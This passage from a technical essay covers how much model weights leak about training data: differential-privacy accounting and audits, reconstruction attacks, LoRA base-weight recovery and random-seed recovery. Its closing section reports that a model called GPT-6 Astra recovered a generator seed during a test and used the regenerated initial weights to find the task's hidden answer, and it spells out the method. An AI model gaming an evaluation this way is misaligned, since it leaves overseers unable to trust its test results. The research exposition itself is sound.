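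Reruns matter most for data that the developer leaves out of the record, because a verifier can't test a model's memory of texts they don't have. In one GPT-2 experiment, the developer secretly added data to a single interval, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more data as computer code. The memory test didn't detect either addition, but the weights moved unusually far in that interval, and a rerun confirmed the discrepancy. Smaller additions in a few intervals would probably go undetected, so the protocol can't yet be used to determine whether a developer trained on a particular copyrighted book.

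With 1% sampling, the seed and memory tests use about 1.3% as much computation as the training run, not counting any reruns. The memory effect gets stronger in larger models but seems to weaken towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low. The seed test has a more basic limit because the developer must have the data before training starts, which rules out reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own data during training.

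## How much privacy is lost when intermediate weights are also visible

A reconstruction attack shows only what one method can recover. Even Ghosh and Bhattacharya's test, which used the true path, measured only how well particular surrogates could replace it. Differential privacy allows a more general comparison because it limits what any method could learn. Researchers have studied this limit for an observer who sees the weights after every step and for one who sees only the final weights. The difference between the two limits measures how much the intermediate weights can reveal.

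### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy compares two runs of a randomised training procedure. Their datasets, D and D′, are identical except that one contains an additional example. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P[output of training on D is in S] ≤ e^ε · P[output of training on D′ is in S] + δ

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. Here δ is a tiny allowance for failure, such as 10⁻⁵, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy.

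The definition limits how well an observer can guess whether training included the additional example, even if the observer knows both datasets and all the training settings. Suppose they wrongly guess "included" in 1% of the runs without the example. If ε is 1, they can correctly guess "included" in at most about 2.7% of the runs with it. If ε is 8, e^ε is about 3,000 and the limit rises to 99.97%, which is hardly any protection.

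Deciding whether a given example was in the training data is easier than reconstructing the example. A strong privacy guarantee against an observer attempting the easier task therefore also limits reconstruction, but a correct guess doesn't mean that the observer could have reconstructed the example.

### DP-SGD and its accounting

DP-SGD, the standard private version of SGD, changes each step in two ways. It clips each example's gradient to a maximum length C and adds random noise to the sum:

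θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − (η/b)(clip(g₁) + … + clip(g_b) + z)

Here g₁ to g_b are the gradients of the b examples in the batch, and z is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation for every weight. Clipping limits the effect of any single example, so the trainer can choose enough noise to hide that effect. According to *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026), Google used differential privacy to train its language model VaultGemma, and Meta publishes an open-source DP-SGD library, Opacus.

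The noise makes models less accurate. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 comparison of private classifiers on CIFAR-10. The best accuracy was 60% with ε around 1, and exceeding 80% took an ε of around 8. If a better calculation showed that the same training leaks less, developers could add less noise for the same guarantee.

The leakage from one step is easy to calculate if the observer knows the starting weights. Over several steps, the additional example affects the weights, which affect every later gradient, and the distribution of the final weights generally has no simple formula. The standard accounting avoids this problem by assuming that the observer sees the weights after every step. Each step is then a separate noisy measurement, and a composition theorem combines the leakage from all of them. The resulting bound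 grows with the square root of the number of steps (Bok, Su and Altschuler, 2024, *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy*).

In the hidden-state setting, the observer sees the final weights but none of the intermediate ones. They may still know the initial weights, the settings and the rest of the data. Hiding the intermediate weights can't help the best possible observer, even though WARP's readouts performed worse with real checkpoints.

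### A signal in one step or in every step

Suppose the loss is linear in the weights, so the gradients don't depend on them. The observer knows the other examples and can subtract their effect from the weight change at each step. This leaves noise with standard deviation σ, plus a signal c if the step used the additional example.

Suppose only one of T steps used the example, and the observer knows which. An observer who sees the weights before and after that step gets a signal-to-noise ratio of c/σ. If only the initial and final weights are visible, the signal is still c, but the noise from all the steps has accumulated to σ√T, so the ratio falls to c/(σ√T). For T = 100, this is ten times smaller.

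Checkpoints in between give intermediate results. The table assumes 100 steps and a signal as large as the noise in one step (c = σ). The last column shows how often the observer detects the example if they accept false alarms in 5% of the runs without it:

| Saved weights | Signal-to-noise ratio | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1 | 26% |
| Every 10 steps | 0.32 | 9.2% |
| Every 25 steps | 0.2 | 7.4% |
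| Endpoints only | 0.1 | 6.1% |

Guessing at random would give 5%, so most of the advantage has gone once the checkpoints are ten steps apart.

The result is different if every step uses the example. The difference between the endpoints then contains a total signal of Tc and total noise of σ√T, so the signal-to-noise ratio is √T·c/σ. An observer who sees every step has T separate measurements, but the best way to combine them is to add them, which gives the same ratio, so hiding the intermediate weights adds no privacy.

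More generally, if k of the T steps use the example, the ratio from the endpoints is √(k/T) times the ratio from the full path. For an example used once in every 100-step epoch, this factor is 0.1 however many epochs the training lasts, because more epochs increase both observers' ratios in the same proportion.

These formulas assume that the observer knows which steps used the example. If the batches are secret and the noise in each step is much larger than c, the observer can't reliably identify those steps, and seeing the steps separately reveals little more.

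### When later steps erase earlier ones

For real losses, the gradients depend on the weights. This can make hiding the path much more effective. In the earlier one-weight model, for example, each step shrinks the effects of all earlier steps by a tenth. Suppose each step adds noise σ, and replacing one example with another shifts the weight by c at every step. After a long run, the total signal is

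c(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10c

The noise shrinks at the same rate, but its variances add, so its standard deviation levels off at about 2.3σ. The signal-to-noise ratio in the final weight therefore levels off at about 4.4c/σ. For an observer who sees every step, the ratio is 10c/σ after 100 steps and 100c/σ after 10,000. Hiding the intermediate weights therefore protects privacy in this case, even though the example affects every step.

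Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved a similar limit for a wide class of convex, or bowl-shaped, losses. The losses must be smooth, meaning that their gradients change at a limited rate, and no gradient may be longer than L. The learning rate η must be small enough, and after every step the algorithm must move the weights back into a fixed region of diameter D if they have left it. With n training examples, the bound on ε is then proportional to

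√min(T, nD/(Lη))

The bound stops growing after about nD/(Lη) steps, roughly the time two runs on neighbouring datasets need to drift to opposite sides of the region. The two runs are at most D apart when the last nD/(Lη) steps begin, whatever happened earlier. From then on, steps on a smooth convex loss never push them further apart if they use the same data, and new noise gradually hides the remaining gap, so only these last steps count towards the bound.

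With 50,000 examples, D = L = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold is around 500,000 steps, or 5,000 epochs with batches of 500. Altschuler and Talwar also prove that their bound is tight up to a constant factor, so for the worst convex losses, hiding the intermediate weights adds little privacy before the threshold.

The influence of earlier steps fades much faster when the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least m everywhere. The threshold drops to about 1/(ηm) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the weights no longer need to stay in a bounded region. Bok and colleagues found the exact privacy loss for full-batch training on such losses. Their result improves on earlier bounds by a factor of two, which they say lets training use half the noise for the same guarantee.

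Neural networks have non-convex losses, so a small difference between two runs can grow, as in the earlier example with two valleys. *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (Chien and Li, 2024) shows that the leakage can still level off if the weights stay in a bounded region and the gradients don't change too abruptly. Some limit is expected, since two runs can never be more than D apart and the noise hides part of any difference. The paper's bound improves on this simple argument, but it levels off later and at a higher value than in the convex case.

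*Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (2023) proved that the privacy loss converges for non-convex losses when the weights are kept in a bounded region. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, consider the proof's conditions unrealistic for large neural networks.

### A loss function that stores the whole path

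Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, shows that hiding the intermediate weights doesn't always improve the privacy guarantee when the loss is non-convex. The counterexample is a loss designed so that the final weights leak as much as all the intermediate weights together.

An observer who sees every step can make the best possible guess about whether the dataset includes the additional example by scoring each step and adding up the scores. Each score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observed change is with and without that example. Annamalai's loss makes the training process do this calculation. The model has one weight, whose high-order digits store the running total and whose low-order digits hold the latest noisy signal.

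Suppose the weight is 120.7, where 120 is the stored total and 0.7 is the latest signal. If this signal is worth 30 points, the next update removes the 0.7, raises the total to 150 and adds a new noisy signal. At the end, the observer reads the total from the final weight and no longer needs the path. Clipping would normally prevent such large updates, but ten billion other examples in the dataset each contribute a tiny part of the update.

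Annamalai ran this training 10,000 times, half of them with the additional example. At theoretical ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 10, the leakage measured from the final weight matched the standard accounting. A few estimates were slightly above the theoretical value because the calculation didn't include confidence intervals.

So no proof can lower the standard ε for every loss. A proof for ordinary neural networks would have to use a property that this loss lacks, and Annamalai leaves open whether those networks have one.

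### Audits that use only the final weights

To measure leakage, an auditor trains many models with and without a chosen example, the canary, and tries to tell the two groups apart. The attack's success rate gives a lower limit on ε. If this limit matches the upper limit from the privacy accounting, the accounting is tight. If it doesn't, a better attack or a better proof may close the gap.

Earlier hidden-state audits often used a mislabelled image as the canary and checked whether the final model had learned the wrong label. Cebere and colleagues instead insert a gradient directly. They choose it before training, give it the maximum length C, and put all that length into a single weight. After training, they measure how far this weight has moved from its initial value.

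Each run included the inserted gradient 250 times, at every step, every 5 steps or every 25 steps, so the runs took 250, 1,250 or 6,250 steps. The standard accounting gives all three the same ε. When every step contained the gradient, the audit matched this ε for two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The audit was harder on a network with only 68 weights, because the gradients of ordinary examples also moved the chosen weight a lot. Choosing the weight that moved least in a simulated run brought the audit's result close to ε again.

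The audit fell short of the upper limit when there were gaps between the insertions, and it fell further short with insertions every 25 steps than with insertions every 5. The straight-line model predicts the same pattern. In that model, the endpoints give 45% of the full path's signal-to-noise ratio with insertions every 5 steps and 20% with insertions every 25.

Cebere and colleagues then tried to close the gap with an adversarially designed loss. In a one-weight model, they inserted a gradient only at the first step and made all later gradients depend on which side of a threshold the weight was on, so that a difference from the first step could influence every later step. They measured the leakage over 25 steps, with batches of 1 to 16 examples. When the batch was large relative to the noise, the final weight leaked as much as the first step alone. When the batch was small relative to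 the noise, the leakage fell but levelled off above zero. With constant gradients, it would have kept falling towards zero in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps.

### An estimate for ordinary models

Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, use the straight-line model to estimate the leakage from the final weights of real networks. In DP-SGD, each step usually includes each example with some probability q, so the number of times that T steps use it is random. If the clipping limit is 1, the estimate comes from comparing these two distributions:

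- **With the example:** Binomial(T, q) + N(0, σ²T)
- **Without it:** N(0, σ²T)

The binomial term counts how often training uses the example, and the normal term is the accumulated noise. The resulting ε is exact if the loss is linear, but only a heuristic for neural networks.

To test it, Steinke and colleagues trained 512 image classifiers with a canary and 512 without for each experiment. They also fine-tuned the language model Gemma 2 on a set of conversations. As canaries, they used tokens that never occurred in the conversations, and they checked how much the embeddings of these tokens had changed.

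| Model | Batch size | Standard ε | Heuristic ε | Audited ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 4,096 | 8 | 6.34 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Steinke and colleagues chose the noise to keep the heuristic ε nearly constant. As batches get smaller, the standard ε more than triples for Gemma 2, while the audited ε hardly changes. Smaller batches require more steps for the same number of epochs, so each step needs less noise to reach the same total. An observer who sees every step could then spot the example more easily, but one who sees only the final weights sees the example's effect obscured by the accumulated noise. The image classifiers' accuracy stayed between 78% and 80%, which suggests that developers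 who publish only the final model may not need the large batches that the standard accounting favours.

The heuristic can underestimate the leakage. In a three-step example with q = 0.1 and σ = 1, it gives an ε of 2.222, but adding a penalty on large weights raises the true value to 2.274. In a wider search over similar cases, the true value never exceeded the heuristic's by more than about 3%.

Two other counterexamples are more serious. In one, a penalty shifts each step's noisy signal into a different weight and protects it from later noise, so the final weights contain the whole history. In the other, malicious training examples make the model store this history, and the privacy loss measured by auditing the final weights matches the standard ε. Steinke and colleagues consider both constructions highly artificial.

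### Worst cases and ordinary training

A differential privacy guarantee must cover the worst dataset, and the standard accounting also covers the worst loss function, including Annamalai's. An audit covers only the attacks that the auditors tried. For the CIFAR-10 classifier with batches of 4,096, the ε for releasing only the final weights is between the audited 1.7 and the proven 8. The heuristic value of 6.34 is a plausible estimate, but nobody has proved that the true value is lower.

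Most of the evidence that hiding intermediate weights improves privacy for ordinary neural networks therefore comes from the failure of known attacks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) calls for future research to develop tight audits that use a real training example and only the final model. Audits that need just one training run are loose even when the auditor sees the intermediate models. The best result in that survey was an ε of about 4.5, compared with a theoretical value of 8. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) has since reached 63% to 84% of the theoretical limit in one run.

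Modi and colleagues show that a low audit result doesn't prove that a model leaks little. They modified DP-SGD to periodically remove unusual examples from training, such as those with the largest gradients. The audited ε fell to nearly zero with almost no loss of accuracy, but the proven ε stayed the same. Either the model leaks less, or the known audits miss what it still leaks. Modi and colleagues also warn that many apparently tight audits, including that of Cebere and colleagues, use statistical shortcuts that can inflate the estimated ε.

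A different training algorithm may be easier to analyse. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Neural Network Training Under the Hidden State Assumption*, train several auxiliary models on separate parts of the data and add noise only when combining them into the model they publish. They prove that the leakage from the final published model can level off even for non-convex losses. Their proof doesn't apply to DP-SGD, and the guarantee requires the auxiliary models to stay secret.

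The benefit of hiding the intermediate weights also depends on the noise that private training adds, which ordinary training lacks. Without that noise, an observer who knows the initial weights, the settings, the batch order and all the data except whether one example was included can run the training with and without that example and compare the results with the final weights. Unless rounding hides the difference, the final weights alone reveal whether the example was included. Real observers rarely know that much, and their uncertainty about the other examples and the batch order can hide an example much as noise does, but it doesn't guarantee privacy.

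## Why unknown initial weights make reconstruction harder

Surrogate paths, replay attacks and WARP's data-mixture estimates all start from the initial weights, as does an observer who reruns training with and without one example. But developers who train a model from scratch often publish only the finished model, because users don't need the random initial weights to run it.

### More unknowns and weaker gradients

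Without the initial weights, the observer can't calculate the weight difference. The endpoint identity gives one equation per weight, but an unknown start also adds one unknown per weight, so a larger network no longer helps. For example, a digit classifier with 7,960 weights gives 7,960 equations. If a single 784-pixel image is missing, there are 784 unknowns when the initial weights are known and 8,744 when they aren't.

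The observer usually knows how the developer drew the initial weights, for example from a normal distribution with a certain spread. The unknown initial weights then act like noise added to every final weight. If the spread is tiny compared with the changes training makes, the noise has little effect on the reconstruction.

The observer can still calculate gradients at the final weights, but these contain less information about the data than the weight difference does. When training has converged, the gradients of the training examples sum to nearly zero, either because they cancel or because each one is tiny. Many other datasets also give a sum near zero. Suppose the earlier one-weight model trains to convergence on two examples, using both at every step. The weight ends at their mean, where the total gradient is zero for every pair with that mean.

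An observer who knows every training example except one can still recover the missing example from a zero gradient if the loss has only one minimum. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) prove this in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* for models such as linear and logistic regression, provided the models include an intercept and training reaches the minimum.

Suppose a developer fits a line to three points, and an attacker who knows the line and two of the points, (0, 0) and (1, 2), wants to find the third. The fitted line is y = 0.5x + 0.5. At the best fit, the three errors (predicted y minus actual y) add up to zero, and so do the errors multiplied by their x values. The known points have errors of 0.5 and −1, so the missing point's error is 0.5. The known errors multiplied by their x values add up to −1, so 0.5x must equal 1, and x is 2. The line predicts 1.5 there, so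 y is 1. The attacker doesn't need to know where training began, because every start leads to the same line.

### How much of the start survives training

Training a neural network can end at many different sets of weights, and the training recipe determines how strongly the initial weights affect the result. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from random weights at 25 scales, with ten random seeds for each scale. They used SGD with a low learning rate and batches of 128. At every scale the networks fitted more than 99.5% of the training images, but their accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% for the smallest initial weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 left the gap almost unchanged.

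With Adam, the gap was only 4.3 percentage points. Well-tuned SGD with a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images eliminated it. Das and colleagues conclude that the settings that help a network do well on new data also erase the influence of its initial weights.

Their tests cover only the overall scale of the initial weights. Two networks with the same accuracy can have very different weights, so a recipe that erases the scale may still preserve traces of the individual random numbers. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that random initial weights give each language model a statistical bias, and that trained models still matched the bias of their own seed (p < 0.01), even with about 7 billion weights. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on the same data with different seeds produce distinguishable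 text, but that the influence of the initial weights faded as training went on.

This kind of fingerprint could help an observer choose between a few candidate seeds, but it doesn't reveal the initial weights. In many networks, the initial weights therefore can't be reconstructed from the evidence they leave, even though they affect the final weights too much to ignore.

### Running training backwards

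Even an observer who knows every batch in order can't simply rewind the training. Under plain SGD, undoing one step means solving

θₜ₋₁ = θₜ + η g(θₜ₋₁)

where g is the gradient on that step's batch. The unknown weights appear on both sides. Suppose that moving the weights by some distance changes the gradient by at most L times that distance. If η is below 1/L, the equation has exactly one solution. The observer can find it by putting θₜ into the right-hand side, putting the result back in, and repeating until it stops changing.

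With larger steps, different initial weights can lead to the same later weights. In the one-weight model, a learning rate of 1 sets the weight equal to the current example, regardless of the weight's previous value.

Small steps make the answer unique, but the calculation is unstable. In the one-weight model with a learning rate of 0.1, each training step multiplies the difference between two starting weights by 0.9. Each backward step therefore divides any error by 0.9, which enlarges it. Going back 100 steps magnifies an error about 38,000 times, and going back 200 steps about 1.4 billion times.

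A final weight of 0.19 stored in 32 bits can be off by up to about 7 × 10⁻⁹. That error grows to about 0.0003 after 100 backward steps, which may be tolerable, and to about 10 after 200 steps, which is far larger than the weight. If the weight is stored in 16 bits, the error can exceed 2 after 100 steps.

In a network with many weights, the error grows at different rates in different directions. In the earlier two-weight example, each step halves u and reduces v by a tenth, so twenty steps from (1, 1) lead to about (0.000001, 0.122). Rounded to three decimal places, these values are (0, 0.122), and twenty backward steps from there give (0, 1.003). This nearly recovers the second weight's starting value but completely loses the first's. In general, a reversed run loses information fastest in directions where the loss curves steeply upwards and slowest where it is flat.

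Weight decay also shrinks the influence of the initial weights, even where the loss is flat. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 0.1, each step multiplies the weights by 0.9999. After 100,000 steps, decay alone has reduced the contribution of the initial weights by a factor of about 22,000.

### The bits that momentum discards

Momentum makes each step easier to undo on paper. An observer who has the final velocity as well as the final weights knows how far the last step moved the weights, and can subtract that movement:

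θₜ₋₁ = θₜ + ηvₜ

The gradient gₜ at those weights then gives the previous velocity:

vₜ₋₁ = (vₜ − gₜ) / β

Here β is the fraction of the old velocity that each step keeps. No equation has the unknown on both sides, so in exact arithmetic the method works for any learning rate. In *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) wanted to use this method to calculate how the training settings affect the final loss without storing the whole trajectory.

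They report that the method "fails utterly" on a real computer. Every backward step divides by β, so rounding errors grow exponentially, and the reversed run ends far from the true starting point. They see this as a basic feature of optimization, which ideally brings every starting point to the same optimum and so can't be inverted.

Multiplying the velocity by β and rounding down loses information. For example, if the velocity is a whole number from 50 to 59 and β is 0.9, the ten possible values become nine, from 45 to 53, because 50 and 51 both become 45. Reducing the number of possible values by 10% discards log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits per weight per step.

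Maclaurin and colleagues make training exactly reversible by saving the discarded information. They store weights and velocities as 64-bit integers and write β as a fraction, such as 9/10. They also keep an extra integer, the buffer. To multiply a velocity by 9/10, the program does the following:

1. It divides the velocity by 10 and appends the remainder to the buffer as a new last digit.
2. It multiplies the quotient by 9.
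3. It divides the buffer by 9, adds the remainder to the velocity, and keeps the quotient as the new buffer.

With an empty buffer, a velocity of 50 becomes 45 and 51 becomes 46. A velocity of 59 also becomes 45, but it leaves a 1 in the buffer, so the program can tell it apart from 50 when running the steps in reverse. The buffer grows by about 0.15 bits per weight per step on average, roughly 200 times less than storing a new 32-bit number each time.

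The developer has to save the buffer during training because it doesn't fit in the finished model. After 10,000 steps, the buffer would hold about 1,500 bits per weight, while a typical release stores 16. The technique could still reduce the memory an attacker needs to differentiate through a long replay of training, because the attacker runs the simulated steps and can save the information needed to reverse them.

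### One missing image, with and without the start

Balle and colleagues also attacked neural networks, again assuming that the attacker knows every training image except one. For these models, no formula gives the missing image, so the attacker learns the relation between images and weights from examples:

1. The attacker collects thousands of other images and trains a "shadow model" for each, using the known training images plus that one.
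2. The attacker trains another network, the reconstructor, to take a shadow model's weights and output its extra image.
3. The attacker gives the reconstructor the weights of the real model.

In the main experiments, every shadow model started from the same initial weights as the real one, and each training step used all the images. The extra image was then almost the only thing that could make the final weights differ. The digit classifiers trained on about 10,000 images and the CIFAR-10 classifiers on about 5,000. The table gives the mean squared error, averaged over 1,000 missing images:

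| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, known start | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Reconstruction, unknown start | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |
| Closest image the attacker already had | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |

When the attacker knew the initial weights, the reconstructions were closer to the missing image than any image in the attacker's collection was. The attack failed when the initial weights were unknown, with an error about three times that of the closest image in the collection. One sentence in the paper's appendix swaps the two MNIST errors, but both of its tables list the larger one under unknown initial weights.

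When the initial weights were unknown, Balle and colleagues' reconstruction error on MNIST stayed between 0.0691 and 0.0695 for all four combinations of learning rate and momentum they tried. When the initial weights were known, it ranged from 0.0041 to 0.0089 across the same combinations. They also trained 5 million shadow models, with 500 different starts for each of 10,000 images, so that the reconstructor could learn to ignore the effect of the start, but the error didn't improve. Not knowing the batch order harmed reconstruction much less, at least when the learning rate was low.

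To find out whether a better attack might succeed, they tried the easier task of deciding whether a given digit was in the training set. They trained 1,000 models with the digit and 1,000 without it, and measured each model's loss on it. The two groups' losses didn't overlap when all the models had the same initial weights, but overlapped almost completely when each model had its own random initial weights.

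Balle and colleagues take this as evidence that reconstruction may be impossible without the initial weights. But their test reduces each model to a single number, the loss on one image. Two groups of models can have the same losses and still differ in their weights, so a test that uses all the weights might separate them. The result shows that a simple test can miss one image among 10,000 when the initial weights are random, but it doesn't prove that no method could find it.

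Even when the attacker knows the initial weights, how well the attack works can depend on what they are. In *Mnemonist*, Shamsabadi, Hayes and colleagues (2023) repeated the attack with 20 different sets of known initial weights on small networks trained on CIFAR-10. With smooth sigmoid activations, the reconstruction loss was always about 0.03. With ReLU, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.29, and they say that an image is confidently recognisable only below about 0.15. The initial weights partly determine which ReLU neurons an image activates, and therefore which weights it changes, so with unlucky initial weights, fewer weights contain information about the image.

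### Reconstructing images without the exact start

In *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, Maciazek and Allison (2025) reconstructed training images knowing the distribution of the initial weights but not their values. Their attacker knows how many training images there were and what kind, but doesn't know any of the images themselves.

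The attack applies to a common way of building classifiers from little data. A developer takes a network trained on a large dataset, replaces its last layer with one or two new layers, and trains only those on a few images. For each experiment, Maciazek and Allison trained 2.56 million shadow models, each with new random initial weights and a new random training set of 10 or 40 images. They then trained a reconstructor to produce a training image from the weights of the new layers.

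They count a reconstruction as successful if it is about as close to one of the training images as an image's nearest neighbour in the dataset typically is. This can happen by luck. A blurred, typical "7" will probably resemble at least one 7 in a large training set. They therefore also estimate the false-positive rate, which is how often a reconstruction matches an image from an unrelated training set. The last two columns give the success rate when the threshold is set so that the false-positive rate is 1%:

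| Images | Success, 10 training images | False positives, 10 training images | Success at 1% false positives, 10 training images | Success at 1% false positives, 40 training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 63.6% | 1.8% | 43.1% | 5.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 38.8% | 6.3% | 21.7% | 4.5% |
| CelebA faces | 44.1% | 0.3% | 38.5% | 4.3% |

With ten training images, the attack clearly recovers real information. With 40, little of its success remains once lucky matches are limited to 1%.

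These results are consistent with those of Balle and colleagues, because the unknown start adds much less noise here. The attacker knows the weights of the large frozen part of the model exactly. The new layers' weights also start very close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.002 for digits and photographs and 0.0002 for faces. A common initialization rule would give about 0.03 for a layer with 1,000 inputs. For digits and photographs, training is a convex problem because only one layer is trained, so different starts lead towards similar solutions. Each image also has far more influence in a training set of ten than in one of 10,000.

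When Maciazek and Allison increased the spread, the attack's success rate fell and its false-positive rate rose until the attack stopped working. But a spread large enough to block the attack completely also made the classifier much less accurate.

### Recovering a hidden base model from its fine-tunes

The initial weights are easiest to obtain when a developer fine-tunes a public model, because anyone can download them, except for those of any new layers the developer added. Balle and colleagues mention two other ways to obtain the initial weights. The developer's published code may contain the random seed, or an attacker may take part in federated training and receive the shared model.

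Knowing the initial weights helps an attacker less when the network is already well trained than when those weights are random. Balle and colleagues first trained a digit classifier to more than 92% accuracy on 10,000 images, then continued training it on other digits and attacked this second stage. The attacker knew the weights at the start of this stage, but the reconstructions were worse than for a network that began with random weights. Balle and colleagues suggest that a nearly converged model depends less on the new images.

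If the base model is secret, several fine-tuned versions of it may be enough to recover it. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, do this for models fine-tuned with LoRA, whose developers have added the adapter to the base weights and published only the sum. For each weight matrix, fine-tuned version i is

Wᵢ = W + Mᵢ

where W is the hidden base matrix and Mᵢ is a change of low rank. The base is the same in every version, so the method, Spectral DeTuning, looks for one matrix W that differs from each Wᵢ by a low-rank matrix:

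1. It takes the average of all the fine-tuned matrices as a first guess for W.
2. It subtracts the guess from each Wᵢ and keeps only the r strongest components of the result, where r is the adapter's rank. This is the new estimate of Mᵢ.
3. It subtracts each estimated Mᵢ from its Wᵢ and averages the results, which gives a better guess for W.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the guess settles.

The search works better if it starts with a lower rank and raises it gradually. An observer who doesn't know the rank can estimate it from pairs of versions. Subtracting one version from another cancels the base and leaves the difference between their adapters, Mᵢ − Mⱼ, whose rank is at most the sum of the two adapters' ranks. The observer can also detect a version that came from a different base, because the difference then has full rank.

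One fine-tuned version can't determine the base, because any low-rank change could explain it. Two versions aren't enough either, even though they give many more equations than unknowns. Suppose the matrices are 2 by 2, each change has rank 1, and the two versions differ by the identity matrix. For any two perpendicular unit vectors u and w, uuᵀ + wwᵀ is the identity, so the changes could be M₁ = uuᵀ and M₂ = −wwᵀ. Each choice of u gives a different base. In larger matrices, further versions narrow the possible bases, because the same base W has to fit them all.

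Horwitz and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier, the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the language model Mistral-7B. For Stable Diffusion, they used adapters that members of the public had shared online. The table converts their results into a typical error per weight:

| Model | Fine-tuned versions | Error after simple averaging | Error with Spectral DeTuning |
|---|---|---|---|
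| Image classifier (ViT) | 5 | 2 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on conversations | 12 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on preferred answers | 8 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻¹² |

The recovered models also behaved almost exactly like the originals. Recovering Mistral took less than five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards and required no training data.

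Once the base weights are known, an observer can calculate the weight difference for every fine-tuned version. Some of the initial values are still unknown, because LoRA normally sets one of its two narrow matrices randomly, and the merged weights don't show those values. The method also doesn't work when fine-tuning changes the full weight matrices without a limit on rank. Horwitz and colleagues call this the most general case and probably the hardest.

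### Solving for the random seed

A network's random initial weights usually come from a short seed, so anyone who finds the seed and has the initialization code can regenerate all of them. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, found OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra doing this during a test of its ability to analyse and modify small networks. In early versions of some tasks, training had left part of the initial weights unchanged. Astra tried to recover the seed in 25 cases and succeeded in 15.

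In one case, it solved for the internal state of the random-number generator, a widely used algorithm called the Mersenne Twister. The generator's state consists of 19,968 bits. Each time the program needs a random weight, the generator outputs a 32-bit number z, and the program uses its last 24 bits to calculate

w = b(2u − 1), where u = (z mod 2²⁴) / 2²⁴

The limit b is one divided by the square root of the neuron's number of inputs. An observer who finds a weight that training never changed can work backwards from it to the 24 bits. For example, if b is 0.5 and the weight is 0.125, then u is 0.625. This is 0.101 in binary, so the 24 bits are 101 followed by 21 zeros.

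The Mersenne Twister produces its outputs by shifting bits, selecting some of them, and combining them with the exclusive-or operation, written ⊕. The result of ⊕ is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. Every output bit is therefore the exclusive-or of certain bits of the state, which is a linear equation in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. For a state of three bits, the equations might be

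s₁ ⊕ s₂ = 1
s₂ ⊕ s₃ = 0
s₁ ⊕ s₂ ⊕ s₃ = 1

Combining the first and third equations gives s₃ = 0. The second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1.

Astra used 833 unchanged weights, which gave 833 × 24 = 19,992 equations. These couldn't determine the whole state, because 31 of its bits affect only the first output. Astra therefore added 31 equations that hold for every state the generator reaches after an update. In total, 19,968 of the equations were independent, as many as there were unknown bits, so only one state fitted.

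Astra then ran the generator backwards. The update is reversible except for part of the first word of the state, and the seed can be computed from the second word. This calculation uses whole numbers, so it doesn't accumulate rounding error as reversed training does. Astra used the seed to regenerate the initial weights, including those that training had changed, and then used those weights to find the hidden answer.

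The method needs unchanged weights because its equations require exact values. When b is 0.5, neighbouring initial weights are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a training update of 0.001 moves a weight past almost 17,000 possible values and gives the wrong final bits. Unchanged weights can be found in frozen layers, in the incoming connections of ReLU neurons that never activate, or in the embeddings of tokens that never occur in the data. Weight decay would change even these weights, but in a known proportion. In a different task, Astra undid 392 steps of decay on weights that had received no gradient. Each step had shrunk them by only 0.00005%, so reversing the decay hardly magnified the rounding errors. A 16-bit release would be harder to use because each weight would provide fewer than 24 bits.

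If the seed has only 32 bits, an observer can also try all 4.3 billion possibilities. Two unchanged weights are usually enough to recognise the right seed, because together they reveal 48 bits. Astra found two seeds this way, after about 0.3 and 1.2 billion attempts. In another task, three searches covered every possible seed and found nothing.

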